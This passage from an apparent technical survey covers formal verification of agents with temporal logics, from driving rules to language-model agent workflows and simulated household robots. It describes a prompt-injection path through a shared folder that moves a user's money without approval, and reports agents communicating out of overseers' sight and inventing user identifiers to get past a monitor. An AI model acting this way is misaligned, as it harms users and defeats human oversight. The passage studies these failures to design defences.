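Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the logic on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that should prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Four of the six rules were precise enough to formalize.

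"Do not hit someone from behind" seems to mean that a car ought to see to it that it hits nobody from behind. But if a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car, no action can meet this duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore require the car to refrain from deliberately causing the collision. An inevitable collision can't be deliberate in their sense, so the car then trivially meets the duty. But the new rule also excuses a car whose own driving made the collision inevitable. They leave such cases to the test engineer. CTL can help with these cases. As an illustration, AG ¬AF rear_collision requires that the car never reach a state from which the collision is inevitable.

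Written as a duty, the rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" requires each car either not to proceed or to have everybody's permission. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, only the second option remains, so the logic implies that the car ought to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas fix this problem by giving the whole group a duty to grant somebody the right of way, and each car a duty not to proceed without it.

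Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious finding is that RSS, as they formalize it, would permit a car to facilitate an accident between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for collisions that involve itself. They formalize this as permission not to refrain from facilitating an accident between others, and in their logic, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it.

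The concern is reasonable, but the formula doesn't cover all their examples. In one, a driver brakes repeatedly, which makes the car behind brake too, and a third car hits the second. The first driver "sees to" this accident only if their action guarantees it whatever the others do. If the third driver could still have stopped in time, the first driver contributed to the accident without seeing to it, and the formula is false.

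#### Checking a duty

To check a duty at the start of a run, the algorithm of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas computes the best and worst value that can follow each first action. It discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst value. It then uses an ordinary CTL* check to see whether every remaining action guarantees the required statement. Apart from the time needed to compute the values, the running time grows with the formula and the model as it does for CTL*.

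With several agents, this comparison can miss duties. Suppose action K leads to a value of 1 if another car brakes and 10 if it doesn't, while K′ leads to 2 and 11. K′ is better whatever the other car does, so only K′ is optimal by the definition. But the ranges 1–10 and 2–11 overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions. If only K′ guarantees the required statement, the algorithm wrongly finds no duty.

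The analysis also assumes that all agents share one set of values. This assumption fits rules that every car follows to avoid collisions anywhere in traffic, but not Naumov and Yew's highway example if each car puts its own passengers first.

### When agents can't see the whole state

An agent can follow a strategy only if it can tell apart the situations in which the strategy requires different moves. Suppose the carriage pushed by the two robots is at position 0, and robot 1 must keep it away from position 1. AG ¬pos1 is false, but ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is true if robot 1 knows the carriage's position. Robot 1 then waits when the carriage is at 0 and pushes when it is at 2, so the carriage stays at 0 or 2 whatever robot 2 does.

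Robot 1 sees the same floor colour at 0 and 2, so it has to make the same move at both. If it always waits, robot 2 can push the carriage from 0 to 2 and on to 1. If it always pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1 as soon as robot 2 waits. Robot 1 therefore has no strategy it can follow to keep the carriage away from 1, and remembering earlier colours wouldn't help.

A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same move in all situations that look the same to the agent. Requiring uniformity makes checking much harder. When the agent has perfect information, a checker can work backwards from the goal, much as it does for AF, because it can choose the best move in each state separately. It can't choose separately when information is imperfect, because a move that is right in one state may be wrong in another that looks identical to the agent. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias,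 Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) compares how hard checking is in the two cases.

| Logic | Cost of checking, relative to the size of the model |
|---|---|
| ATL, perfect information | Polynomial time |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | Complete for Δ₂ᴾ (polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP problems) |
| ATL, imperfect information, full memory | Undecidable: no algorithm works for every model |

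*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method for agents without memory. The algorithm guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the arrows that the strategy never uses and runs an ordinary CTL check on what remains. An agent with 20 local states and two moves in each has 2²⁰ possible strategies, or about a million. With 3,400 local states, roughly the average in the rescue teams' model, it would have about 10¹⁰²³.

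Real models also start as short programs that expand into very large graphs. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) studies uniform strategies without memory, the type relevant to MCMAS, and notes that the exact complexity of verification, measured against the size of such short descriptions, is still not fully understood.

Other logics combine choices with CTL's operators. In *Reasoning about Choice*, van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge treat a choice as the removal of arrows, so ◇AF happy means that the agent can restrict its own behaviour to make happiness inevitable. Ghosh and Smith's algorithm also deletes arrows, but the designer decides which. Model checking takes polynomial time for CTL but becomes PSPACE-complete when ◇ is added, even for one agent with perfect information. In Arias and colleagues' Strategic CTL, the formula ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩(AG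 ¬crash ∧ EF intervention) means that the drone has a single strategy that prevents every crash and leaves it possible for a person to intervene. For agents with imperfect information and no memory, model checking Strategic CTL is in the same complexity class as model checking ATL.

A designer can often avoid the slow search for a uniform strategy. If AF safe is true, every strategy ensures safety, including the uniform ones. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F safe is false with perfect information, it is also false with imperfect information, because seeing less gives an agent no additional strategies. Both tests are fast relative to the size of the graph. The search is necessary only when AF safe is false and the agent could ensure safety if it saw everything. This is the case for the carriage, and may be for many vehicles with limited sensors.

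## Language-model agents that delegate tasks to one another

The drones, cars and robots described so far had a fixed list of moves, which an engineer could write into a graph. An agent built on a large language model chooses its next step by generating text, and it may split a request into parts and pass them to other agents. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) model the software that passes tasks between agents, not the inside of the language model, and state 30 temporal properties that this software should have.

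### A host agent and its helpers

The running example is a financial planner. A user asks it to "create a budget and invest $1,000". The host agent, which deals with the user, divides the request into three sub-tasks. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment.

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and delegate work. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its capabilities and address. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. In the planner, the host uses A2A to give the data agent its sub-task, and the transaction agent uses MCP to call the bank's software.

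Allegrini and colleagues worry about combining MCP, which treats tools as trusted, with A2A, which has to handle agents that may not be. For example, an agent without access to a sensitive tool could send an innocent-looking request to an agent that has access. Two agents could also pass a task back and forth forever.

The host-agent model has four main parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Core | Works out what the user wants, with a language model, and asks if the request is unclear |
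| Registry | Lists the available agents and tools with their capabilities |
| Orchestrator | Schedules the sub-tasks and combines their results |
| Communication layer | Sends each sub-task to an agent or tool and brings back the answer |

The language model arranges the sub-tasks in a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow from one sub-task to another means that the first must finish before the second can start. This graph is a plan rather than a Kripke structure, in which one state might have the market data complete, the risk calculation running and the investment waiting.

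Because the host makes a new plan for each request, a model that covers every request must include every plan the host might produce. Three named sub-tasks can depend on one another in 25 ways without a cycle, and six can in 3,781,503 ways. An engineer therefore has to either set a low limit on the number of sub-tasks or wait until a plan exists and check only that plan.

The task-lifecycle model follows a single sub-task through 11 states. The sub-task starts in CREATED, may wait in AWAITING DEPENDENCY, and becomes READY once the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. The host then sends it out (DISPATCHING) or does it internally, and it goes through IN PROGRESS to COMPLETED. If it fails, it moves to FAILED, from which the host may try again (RETRY SCHEDULED) or choose another agent (FALLBACK SELECTED). ERROR means all recovery has failed, and CANCELED means the user or an outside agent has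 canceled the sub-task.

### What the host must do

The first 16 properties concern the host. The table gives seven of them in simplified notation, with the numbers and categories that Allegrini and colleagues use. A formula that mentions a sub-task t stands for one formula per sub-task in the plan.

| No. | Formula | In words | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP1 | AG(request → AF response) | Every request eventually gets a response | Liveness |
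| HP4 | AG(plan_built → AF invoke(t)) | The host eventually starts every planned sub-task | Liveness |
| HP9 | AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)) | The host calls an agent or tool e only if e has passed validation | Safety |
| HP10 | AG(invoke(t) → completed(u)), for each u that t depends on | A sub-task starts only after those it depends on | Safety |
| HP11 | AG(response → was_invoked(t)) | The user gets a response only after the host has started every sub-task | Safety |
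| HP13 | AG(A2A_call → AF A2A_response) | No call to another agent stays pending for ever | Fairness |
| HP15 | EF response | A response is reachable | Reachability |

HP1 doesn't connect a response to its own request. If two requests are open, a response to the second satisfies the formula for both. The engineer can prevent this by numbering the requests and writing a separate formula for each, such as AG(request₁ → AF response₁).

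HP9, HP10 and HP11 each require one thing to happen only after another, but CTL's operators describe only present and future states. A plain AG is still enough because the model's present state includes a record of the relevant past. For instance, "Completed(u)" becomes true when u finishes and stays true. In the planner, HP10 becomes AG(invoke_investment → risk_completed), which requires the planning agent to have calculated the risk before the transaction agent invests.

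HP11 checks for the wrong past event in this example. It requires only that the host has started every sub-task, so the host could tell the user that the $1,000 is invested while the bank is still processing the order. Replacing "was_invoked" with "completed" would prevent that, but it causes a problem when a sub-task fails.

HP9 depends on a validation module, which Allegrini and colleagues assume works correctly. Even a correct module only establishes that an agent passed certain tests. Allegrini and colleagues also describe prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A malicious outside agent could use prompt injection to make the transaction agent pay the wrong account. If the transaction agent had passed validation, HP9 would hold throughout the attack. HP9 also holds when an agent without access to a tool gets a validated agent to use it.

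#### Misleading categories

HP13 and HP14, which is the same formula for MCP calls, have the form AG(trigger → AF response). This form normally expresses a liveness requirement, whereas a fairness constraint is an assumption. If the engineer assumes that every call gets a response, the checker ignores all paths on which an agent never responds, and a host that only waits can satisfy HP1. If the engineer requires a response, an agent that never responds produces a counterexample, and the host needs a timeout. Allegrini and colleagues call the property an assumption but also say that a call must end in a result or in a failure such as a timeout. If "A2A_response" includes timeouts, the host can guarantee HP13 even if the other agent never responds.

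The label "completeness" also overstates what this category guarantees. Allegrini and colleagues define completeness as a guarantee that the system will find a valid plan if one exists. The category's only formula, HP12, requires every request to lead to a plan or to a clarification of what the user wants, so even a useless plan would satisfy it. HP12 also follows from two earlier properties, which require the host to eventually work out the user's intent (HP2) and then eventually build a plan (HP3).

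HP15 is weaker than its description, in which it is "always possible" for the host to reply. Its formula, EF response, requires only that a reply be reachable from the starting state, so a host that answers one request and then freezes would satisfy it. AG EF response matches the description.

Of the 30 properties, 15 have the form AG(trigger → AF response), 8 use AG alone, 5 combine AG with AX, and 2 use EF. Nearly all of the rescue teams' formulas used AX. The 15 properties with AF set no deadline, so a planner that invests the money ten years later can still satisfy them.

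### The life of a sub-task

Four of the 14 lifecycle properties, again in simplified notation, are:

- TL1: AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ canceled))
- TL8: AG(completed → previous_state = in_progress)
- TL9: AG(error → AX error)
- TL12: AG((failed ∧ ¬has_fallbacks) → AX(retry_scheduled ∨ error ∨ canceled))

TL1 means that every sub-task eventually ends, successfully or not. The lifecycle contains a loop from FAILED through RETRY SCHEDULED, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS back to FAILED. Unless the model limits retries, the checker will return that loop as a counterexample. Allegrini and colleagues mention retries being exhausted, so they seem to intend a limit, which the engineer would represent with a counter.

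TL8 says that a sub-task can enter COMPLETED only from IN PROGRESS. The variable "previous_state" needs a careful definition. A finished sub-task stays in COMPLETED at the next step. If "previous_state" means the state one step earlier, it is now COMPLETED, and TL8 is false of a sub-task that did nothing wrong. The variable has to record the last different state. An engineer can also avoid the variable by looking forward from the states before completion, as in this illustration:

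AG((¬in_progress ∧ ¬completed) → AX ¬completed).

Under the formula, a sub-task can enter COMPLETED only from IN PROGRESS. This covers every way of reaching COMPLETED, because every sub-task starts in CREATED.

TL9 makes ERROR permanent. Together, AG and AX carry the condition from each step to the next, so AG(error → AG error) would mean the same. TL9 remains true if the model lets only one sub-task change at each step, since it requires only that a sub-task in ERROR stay in ERROR. TL12, however, becomes false if another sub-task changes state first, as the escalation rule did when the two drones took turns.

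### When a sub-task fails for good

Some of the properties conflict when a sub-task fails permanently, although each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the host has built the financial plan, and the data agent's sub-task then ends in ERROR because the market-data service has closed down. TL9 keeps the sub-task in that state. The risk calculation depends on the market data, so HP10 forbids the host to start it, but HP4 requires the host to start it eventually.

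The user doesn't get an answer either. HP1 requires a response, but HP11 forbids one until the host has started every sub-task, which it can't do. With a fixed plan, these formulas can all be true only in a model where no sub-task that others depend on fails permanently. The lifecycle model explicitly allows such failures, and Allegrini and colleagues want to contain the damage by not running a sub-task whose dependency has failed.

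The host could escape by building a new plan without the missing data. The formulas would then have to say which plan they refer to. A simpler repair is to define "abandoned(t)" as true when t has ended in ERROR or CANCELED, or depends directly or indirectly on a sub-task that has. Two illustrative formulas can then replace HP4 and HP11:

- AG(plan_built → AF(invoke(t) ∨ abandoned(t)))
- AG(response → (completed(t) ∨ abandoned(t)))

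The host may now tell the user that the plan has failed, but it must not report success while the bank is still working. It still can't start the risk calculation without the data.

### An instruction that endangers somebody else

None of the 30 properties describes an ethical dilemma. They specify when the host should plan, call, wait and reply, regardless of whether an investment harms anyone. A requirement about an ethical dilemma must include statements about the people affected.

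In an invented example, the user tells the planner to free up money by cancelling a monthly payment. After the host has built the plan, the data agent discovers that the payment rents a breathing machine for the user's father. The instruction now conflicts with a third party's safety. The following two formulas are illustrations, in which "conflict" is true when the system has recognised such a case and "person_decided" stays true once a person has ruled on it:

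1. AG(conflict → A[¬cancel_payment U person_decided])
2. AG(person_refused → AG ¬cancel_payment)

The first requires that somebody eventually decides, and forbids the host to cancel the payment before then. The second makes a refusal final. It contradicts HP4 as Allegrini and colleagues wrote it, because HP4 requires the host to start every planned sub-task, including the cancellation. Counting a refused sub-task as abandoned removes the contradiction.

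The formulas do not specify who decides. If the user decides, the person who gave the dangerous instruction also rules on it, much as the silver commander ruled on the team's own hangar. The father may be the better judge, but the system may have no way to reach him. Both formulas also depend on correct labels, as Drechsler and Plump's program did, and they are vacuously true if the language model never identifies what the payment is for.

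### What researchers have checked

Allegrini and colleagues specify their properties but don't report running a model checker. Their case study matches the properties to four points in the architecture where an attack could be stopped, such as the registry. They leave automatically deriving models from code and looking for violations to future work. Nobody has shown that the financial planner or any other system satisfies their formulas.

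*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and classes only four as model checking. One of the four checks whether a language model's division of work among several robots could lead to collisions or tasks done in the wrong order. According to the review, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and verifying how agents interact remains an open problem. Checking each agent separately doesn't reveal collusion, or an error that spreads from one agent to the next. The review is not exhaustive, since a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed.

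Larger graphs are manageable when the workflow is fixed in advance. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph from the code of common agent frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentProof's extraction is close to the automatic derivation that Allegrini and colleagues propose, but it doesn't work for a host that generates its plan during the run.

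#### Checking a plan before it runs

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses CTL to check each new plan before the agent acts on it. It builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model processes untrusted material, such as emails, and can't call any tools. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite graph and passes it to nuXmv, a model checker in the NuSMV family.

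The graph records which tools the plan has called and where each piece of data came from. Data derived from several sources counts as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy of them. In one plan, the agent reads messages in a channel, uses the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The address comes from untrusted text, so a rule that allows only trusted recipients would stop the plan before the agent read any messages.

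Among the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues give are:

- AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))
- AG(host_from_untrusted_model → A[¬isolate_host U confirm_host])
- AF done

The names are slightly simplified. "Tainted" means that data may come from an untrusted source. In the second rule, a "host" is a computer that a security team may cut off from the network, and the rule requires confirmation before the agent does so. Because of the "until", the rule also rejects a plan that neither confirms nor isolates the computer. If that plan should be acceptable, the engineer can use the form suggested earlier for the hangar crash, ¬E[¬confirm_host U (isolate_host ∧ ¬confirm_host)].

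A loop in the plan becomes a free choice between repeating and leaving, which keeps the graph finite. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that this may block some safe plans. AF done would fail for every plan with a loop, as TL1 does when retries are unlimited, unless the engineer limits the repetitions or adds a fairness constraint.

When a check fails, CaMeLoT translates the counterexample into plain language and asks the first model to repair the plan. This is useful because the planner can add a missing approval before the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear-time logic would have been enough for all their examples, so such rules don't depend on CTL.

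#### Checking the record of a run

*AgentVerify* (2026) writes all 23 of its templates in linear temporal logic and mentions CTL* only as a possible extension. The preprint treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state system. The templates cover memory, tool calls, MCP requests and contact with people. One template, G(request → F response), corresponds to HP14.

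Another template requires a person to confirm a critical action within the next k steps. An agent could satisfy it by deleting a database and getting confirmation afterwards. A separate template for high-risk tools requires approval beforehand.

The experiments analysed recorded runs, each of which is a single path, so they don't show what holds on all paths. On 15 synthetic scenarios, the analysis of complete records was 86.67% accurate. A simpler method that only checked conditions before and after each action was 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. A monitor that checked the agent during the run was 6.67% accurate, because many violations spanned more steps than it could track. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and Dantas and colleagues rate it at high risk of bias. Its results give little reason to prefer temporal formulas to simple conditions on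 these scenarios, though conditions on single actions can't express a rule about a sequence.

A formula may also mean something other than what the designer intended. *AgentVerify* includes a program that turns English requirements into formulas. All its formulas were valid, but it assigned only 87% of the requirements to the right category. Dantas and colleagues report a larger gap for a language used to describe planning problems. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote grammatically valid problems 96.1% of the time but correct ones only 24.8% of the time. A checker can still return "true" for a wrong formula, and a designer who can't read the formula will take this to mean that the system meets the requirement.

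#### Checking what agents say

The aircraft agent in an earlier section stored its beliefs explicitly, so a checker could test a formula about them. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, point out that a language model has no such store, so they propose examining what the agent asserts in conversation. A verification agent questions the language-model agent, or listens while it talks to a person, and translates each assertion into a logical rule. It then combines these rules with the rules of the dialogue and the required properties, and tests whether the whole set is consistent.

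In their example, the agent asserts that q follows from p and that r follows from q. If the requirements include that r must not follow from p, the set is contradictory and the test fails. For the financial planner, p might be "the fund is registered", q "the fund is safe" and r "the user should invest all her savings". The agent never states that registration is a reason to invest everything, but its two assertions imply it.

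The proposal appeared in a track for new ideas at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and contains no CTL formulas and no tested program. Nieves and colleagues acknowledge that the difficult part is translating free conversation into logic reliably. A failed test also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the agent's assertions or in a requirement that is too strict, and the test would miss a lie that contradicted nothing else in the set.

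### Channels missing from the model

A proof of AG p covers only the transitions in the model, so it doesn't apply to anything else the real agents can do. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another. A model that represented those agents as isolated would have contained no path where they exchanged a message, so a checker would have confirmed AG ¬message_exchanged.

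Suppose the financial planner's agents can exchange information only through the host, which approves every transfer of money. AG(transfer → approved) is true in the model. In the real system, the data agent and the transaction agent also have access to the same folder of temporary files. The following run is then possible:

1. The data agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to pay a certain account.
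2. It saves the text of the page in the shared folder.
3. The transaction agent opens the file and follows the instruction.
4. The money leaves the user's account without approval.

The checker can't find this run under any setting, because the graph has no arrow for step 3. HP9 doesn't help either, since both agents may have passed validation.

The opposite mistake, including an arrow that the real system lacks, is less dangerous for requirements on all paths. The table applies when the states and labels are otherwise right and "not" is used only on basic statements, as in the 30 properties.

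| Mistake in the model | A "true" verdict for AG, AF or AX | A "true" verdict for EF |
|---|---|---|
| An extra arrow | Still correct | May be wrong |
| A missing arrow | May be wrong | Still correct |

A requirement on all paths stays true when paths are removed, but adding a path can make it false. The reverse is true of EF, which requires only one path. An engineer who is unsure whether two agents can communicate should therefore add the arrow between them before checking an AG requirement. CaMeLoT handles loops on the same principle.

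Models built around a protocol are especially likely to be missing transitions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a system in which every transition is one MCP operation, such as calling a tool or reading a resource. If an agent opens a shared file by some other means, the model has no transition for it. Runtime checks have a similar limitation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) presents software that tests messages between negotiating agents as they pass through it, but can't test messages sent another way. The paper deliberately does not try to prove anything about the full state space.

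An engineer could add arrows for every possible exchange between agents. Any AG requirement that still held would be well supported, but most would probably fail, because any agent in the model could learn anything at any time. It seems more practical to put the control in the bank's software, where all the routes end. If that software refuses every transfer without the host's approval, AG(transfer → approved) stays true when the engineer adds the shared folder to the model. The transaction agent can still read the malicious instruction, but the software refuses the payment.

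This requires that no transfer can bypass the bank's software and that no agent can forge an approval. Forgery is a realistic concern. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, and the agents responded by inventing user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The study used two language models and one benchmark, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. A designer should still define "approved" as "the host issued this approval" and have the bank's software verify that, instead of accepting any message that contains an approval number.

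## When "all paths" means sampled or probable paths

The requirements on the financial planner mostly concerned the software around the language model. The model's own behavior is harder to check because nobody can list everything it might do. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens. Each reply usually becomes part of the next prompt, so the agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far.

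*AgentVerify* treats the model as a source of arbitrary choices. A household robot modeled this way might do anything at any time, so it would break most safety rules. An engineer can instead check a sample of the robot's runs, or fix its choices and compute how likely a violation is.

### Checking a sample of runs

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated homes to test robots controlled by language models. It explains that a realistic home has too many states to check, and that nobody has a usable model of the probabilities of a language model's outputs.

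To write the safety rules, experts tag types of object by hazard, such as "liquid" or "dangerous appliance", and write templates that refer to the tags. A program then fills in the objects found in each scene. The templates are in LTL, and the program converts them to CTL by putting A in front of the temporal operators.

| Rule | CTL version, in simplified notation |
|---|---|
| Never put a liquid next to electronics | AG ¬next_to(liquid, electronics) |
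| An appliance that is on must eventually be off | AG(on → AF off) |
| If the stove is on, put the saucepan on it right after | AG(stove_on → AX pan_on_stove) |
| An unplugged appliance stays off until it is plugged in | AG(unplugged → A[off U plugged_in]) |

The language model writes a plan and then several sequences of actions to carry it out. The simulator runs each sequence from the same starting state. The runs form a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a path from the root until they diverge. The checker starts at the root and uses the same equations for AG and AF as ordinary model checking, treating a state's children as its next states. A[p U q] is true at a state if q is true there, or if p is true there and A[p U q] is true at every child.

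The last state of a run has no children. In that state, AG p is true if p is true, AF p is false unless p is true, A[p U q] is false unless q is true, and AX p is always false.

In the paper's example, a robot has to cut an apple in the living room. The robot is in the kitchen in State 1 and in the living room in State 2. The runs then diverge, and the robot picks up the apple in State 4-1 on one branch and in State 3-2 on another. All four formulas below are true at State 1.

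| Formula | Reason |
|---|---|
| AG at(table, living_room) | The table never moves |
| at(robot, kitchen) → AX at(robot, living_room) | Only State 2 follows State 1 |
| A[on(apple, table) U holding(robot, apple)] | The apple stays on the table until State 4-1 or State 3-2 |
| AF holding(robot, apple) | The robot picks up the apple on every branch |

I have corrected two of these. The paper writes "until" with an arrow and puts the whole implication about the rooms inside AX. That version tests the implication in State 2, where it is vacuously true because the robot has left the kitchen.

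With 100 runs, checking the merged tree took 0.82 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for checking each run separately. Both methods give the same verdict for the four types of rule above, because every branch below a state is the rest of some recorded run. The tree therefore contains no information about runs that nobody sampled.

#### How the robots did

Zhan and colleagues ran each model five times per task on 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. Some models received a text description of the scene, and others also received images. The table gives selected results as percentages of runs.

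| Model | Input | Reached the goal | Broke no rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 67.8 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 60.2 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Text | 54.7 | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | Images | 54.8 | 67.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Images | 30.5 | 77.3 | 15.6 |

Gemma broke the fewest rules. On the longer tasks, 87.6% of its runs were safe, but only 4.8% reached the goal. This makes its safety record less impressive, because a robot that gets little done has few chances to break a rule.

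A safe plan can also become unsafe when the robot carries it out. In one run, the plan looked harmless, but the robot caused a collision when it tried to open an overhead cabinet while holding a wine bottle.

Claude Opus 4.7's safety score rose by 10.8% when it received the counterexamples and could revise its actions up to three times, and by 5.2% with feedback from a language model acting as judge. The judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs.

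### When the recording stops

In ordinary CTL, paths are infinite, so no finite run can refute AF p. On a recorded run, AF p means p happens before the recording stops. If the recording had stopped one step before State 4-1, "AF holding" would have been false, even though the robot was about to pick up the apple. A longer recording could change a "false" verdict for AF or a "true" verdict for AG.

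| Formula | If the recorded runs satisfy it | If a recorded run violates it |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | p may fail later | The violation is final |
| AF p | p has happened in every recorded run | p may happen later |
| AG(p → AF q) | p may occur later without q | q may follow later |

In a cooking task from Zhan and colleagues, the goal is to have the oven on with a saucepan on top, and one rule requires that an oven that is on must eventually be off. A run that stops at the goal breaks this rule, but on an infinite path the robot could reach the goal and turn the oven off later.

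Whether the violation is real depends on why the run stopped. If the robot has finished its work, the oven stays on and the violation should be reported. An engineer can model this case by adding a transition from the last state to itself. If only the recording has ended, "undecided" would be a better verdict than "false".

### What clean runs can establish

Even for AG, "all paths" now means "all sampled paths". If 2% of a robot's runs are unsafe, the probability that 50 independent runs are all safe is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. When that happens, the checker would report that AG ¬unsafe is true of the tree.

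If all n sampled runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is the rate r at which that result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Clean runs | Chance of this result if 2% of runs are unsafe | 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

The AI2-THOR tests used five runs per task, so they provide very little evidence about any one task. However, a single unsafe run is enough to refute AG ¬unsafe for the simulated robot.

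These bounds require independent runs of a process that stays the same. Zhan and colleagues point out that a robot's behaviour varies with the prompt, the sampling temperature and the model version, so they don't claim such bounds. In their printed algorithm, the model writes a single plan and then all the action sequences for it. Fifty runs of one plan without a violation are little evidence about the next plan the model might write. Zhan and colleagues describe their method as a way to detect violations and say it gives no formal guarantee.

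### From one robot to several

The robot in these tests acts alone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that high-level plans could allow an extension to several agents, but each node of the tree would then need to record the joint state of all the robots. The engineer would have to decide whether the robots move together or in turn, since this affects every rule with AX. If the robots exchange messages, the simulator would have to vary the order and delay of their messages as well as the models' replies.

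The number of branches also grows quickly. Five sampled actions for each of three robots can combine in 125 ways at a single step. Some accidents happen only when two robots make a mistake in the same run. If each robot independently makes a mistake in 2% of runs, both do in 0.04%, and it takes 7,488 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

Completing 7,488 runs may take too long when an agent uses a language model. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), researchers gave one agent in a simulated population a language model. Twenty runs of 60 steps took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 7,488 runs would take about 39 days, and adding a second language-model agent would roughly double the time if the two took turns.

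### Putting a probability in place of "all"

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" with a bound on the probability of the paths that satisfy a property. For example, P≥0.99[¬collision U goal] means that the probability that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way is at least 0.99. The model is a Markov chain, which is like a Kripke structure with a probability on each arrow. Dantas and colleagues mention ProbGuard, a tool that uses PCTL to bound the probability of visiting unsafe states.

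Even P≥1 can be weaker than A. If the person in the small drone model has a fixed positive chance of answering at each step, P≥1[F resolved] is true in both dilemma states, but AF resolved is false in both.

"Always" needs care too. Suppose that the drone acts alone in 2% of its dilemmas and keeps meeting new ones. The probability of no greater harm falls to 36% after 50 dilemmas and towards zero after that, so P≥p[G ¬greater_harm] is false for every p above zero. A designer can instead set the bound for each dilemma:

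AG(dilemma → P≥0.98[¬greater_harm U lesser_harm]).

#### Checking a language model's choices

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, check such formulas on small tasks. The engineer first describes the environment by giving, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next states. The tool then builds the Markov chain as follows:

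1. It turns the current state into a prompt and sends the prompt to the language model.
2. It reads an action from the reply, or uses a default action if it can't find a valid one.
3. It adds the states that can follow that action.
4. It repeats these steps for each new state until no new states appear.

The model checker Storm then computes the probability of the bad event. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

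| Task | Bad event | Probability with the language models | Probability with the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Running out of fuel | 0 for two, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen lake | Falling into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock market | Bankruptcy | 0 for three, 0.15 for one, no result within five hours for one | 0 |

Mistral 7B was the only model that never fell into the water, but it never reached the goal either. The shortest route from the start to the goal on the four-by-four lake grid passes through seven positions, and only four positions were reachable under Mistral's choices. Checking P≥0.8[¬water U goal] would have exposed this, because the formula also requires the agent to reach the goal.

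These results are exact for the modelled environment and one way of querying the language model. Gross and colleagues used a fixed random seed so that each prompt produced the same reply every time. The probabilities in the lake task therefore come from the slippery ice, not from variation in the model's replies. A different seed, prompt or default action could produce a different policy, which would need its own check. The prompt contains only the current state, so the results don't cover an agent that remembers earlier steps.

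It may be impossible to get a fixed policy from a hosted model. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, points out that cloud services don't guarantee identical replies even at temperature 0, where the model always selects the most likely token. In Gross's method, a language model writes the weights of a small neural network, which then makes all the decisions. The network doesn't change after model checking, so the result remains valid.

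In his taxi task, the network had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. All six attempts produced a network that did this with probability 1. During one attempt, the language model corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, and the share of states with an optimal choice rose from 37.9% to 98.4%. But the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0, because one of the remaining errors led to a violation. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the network. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the method is still far from being usable on a household robot.

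### When a language model writes the formula

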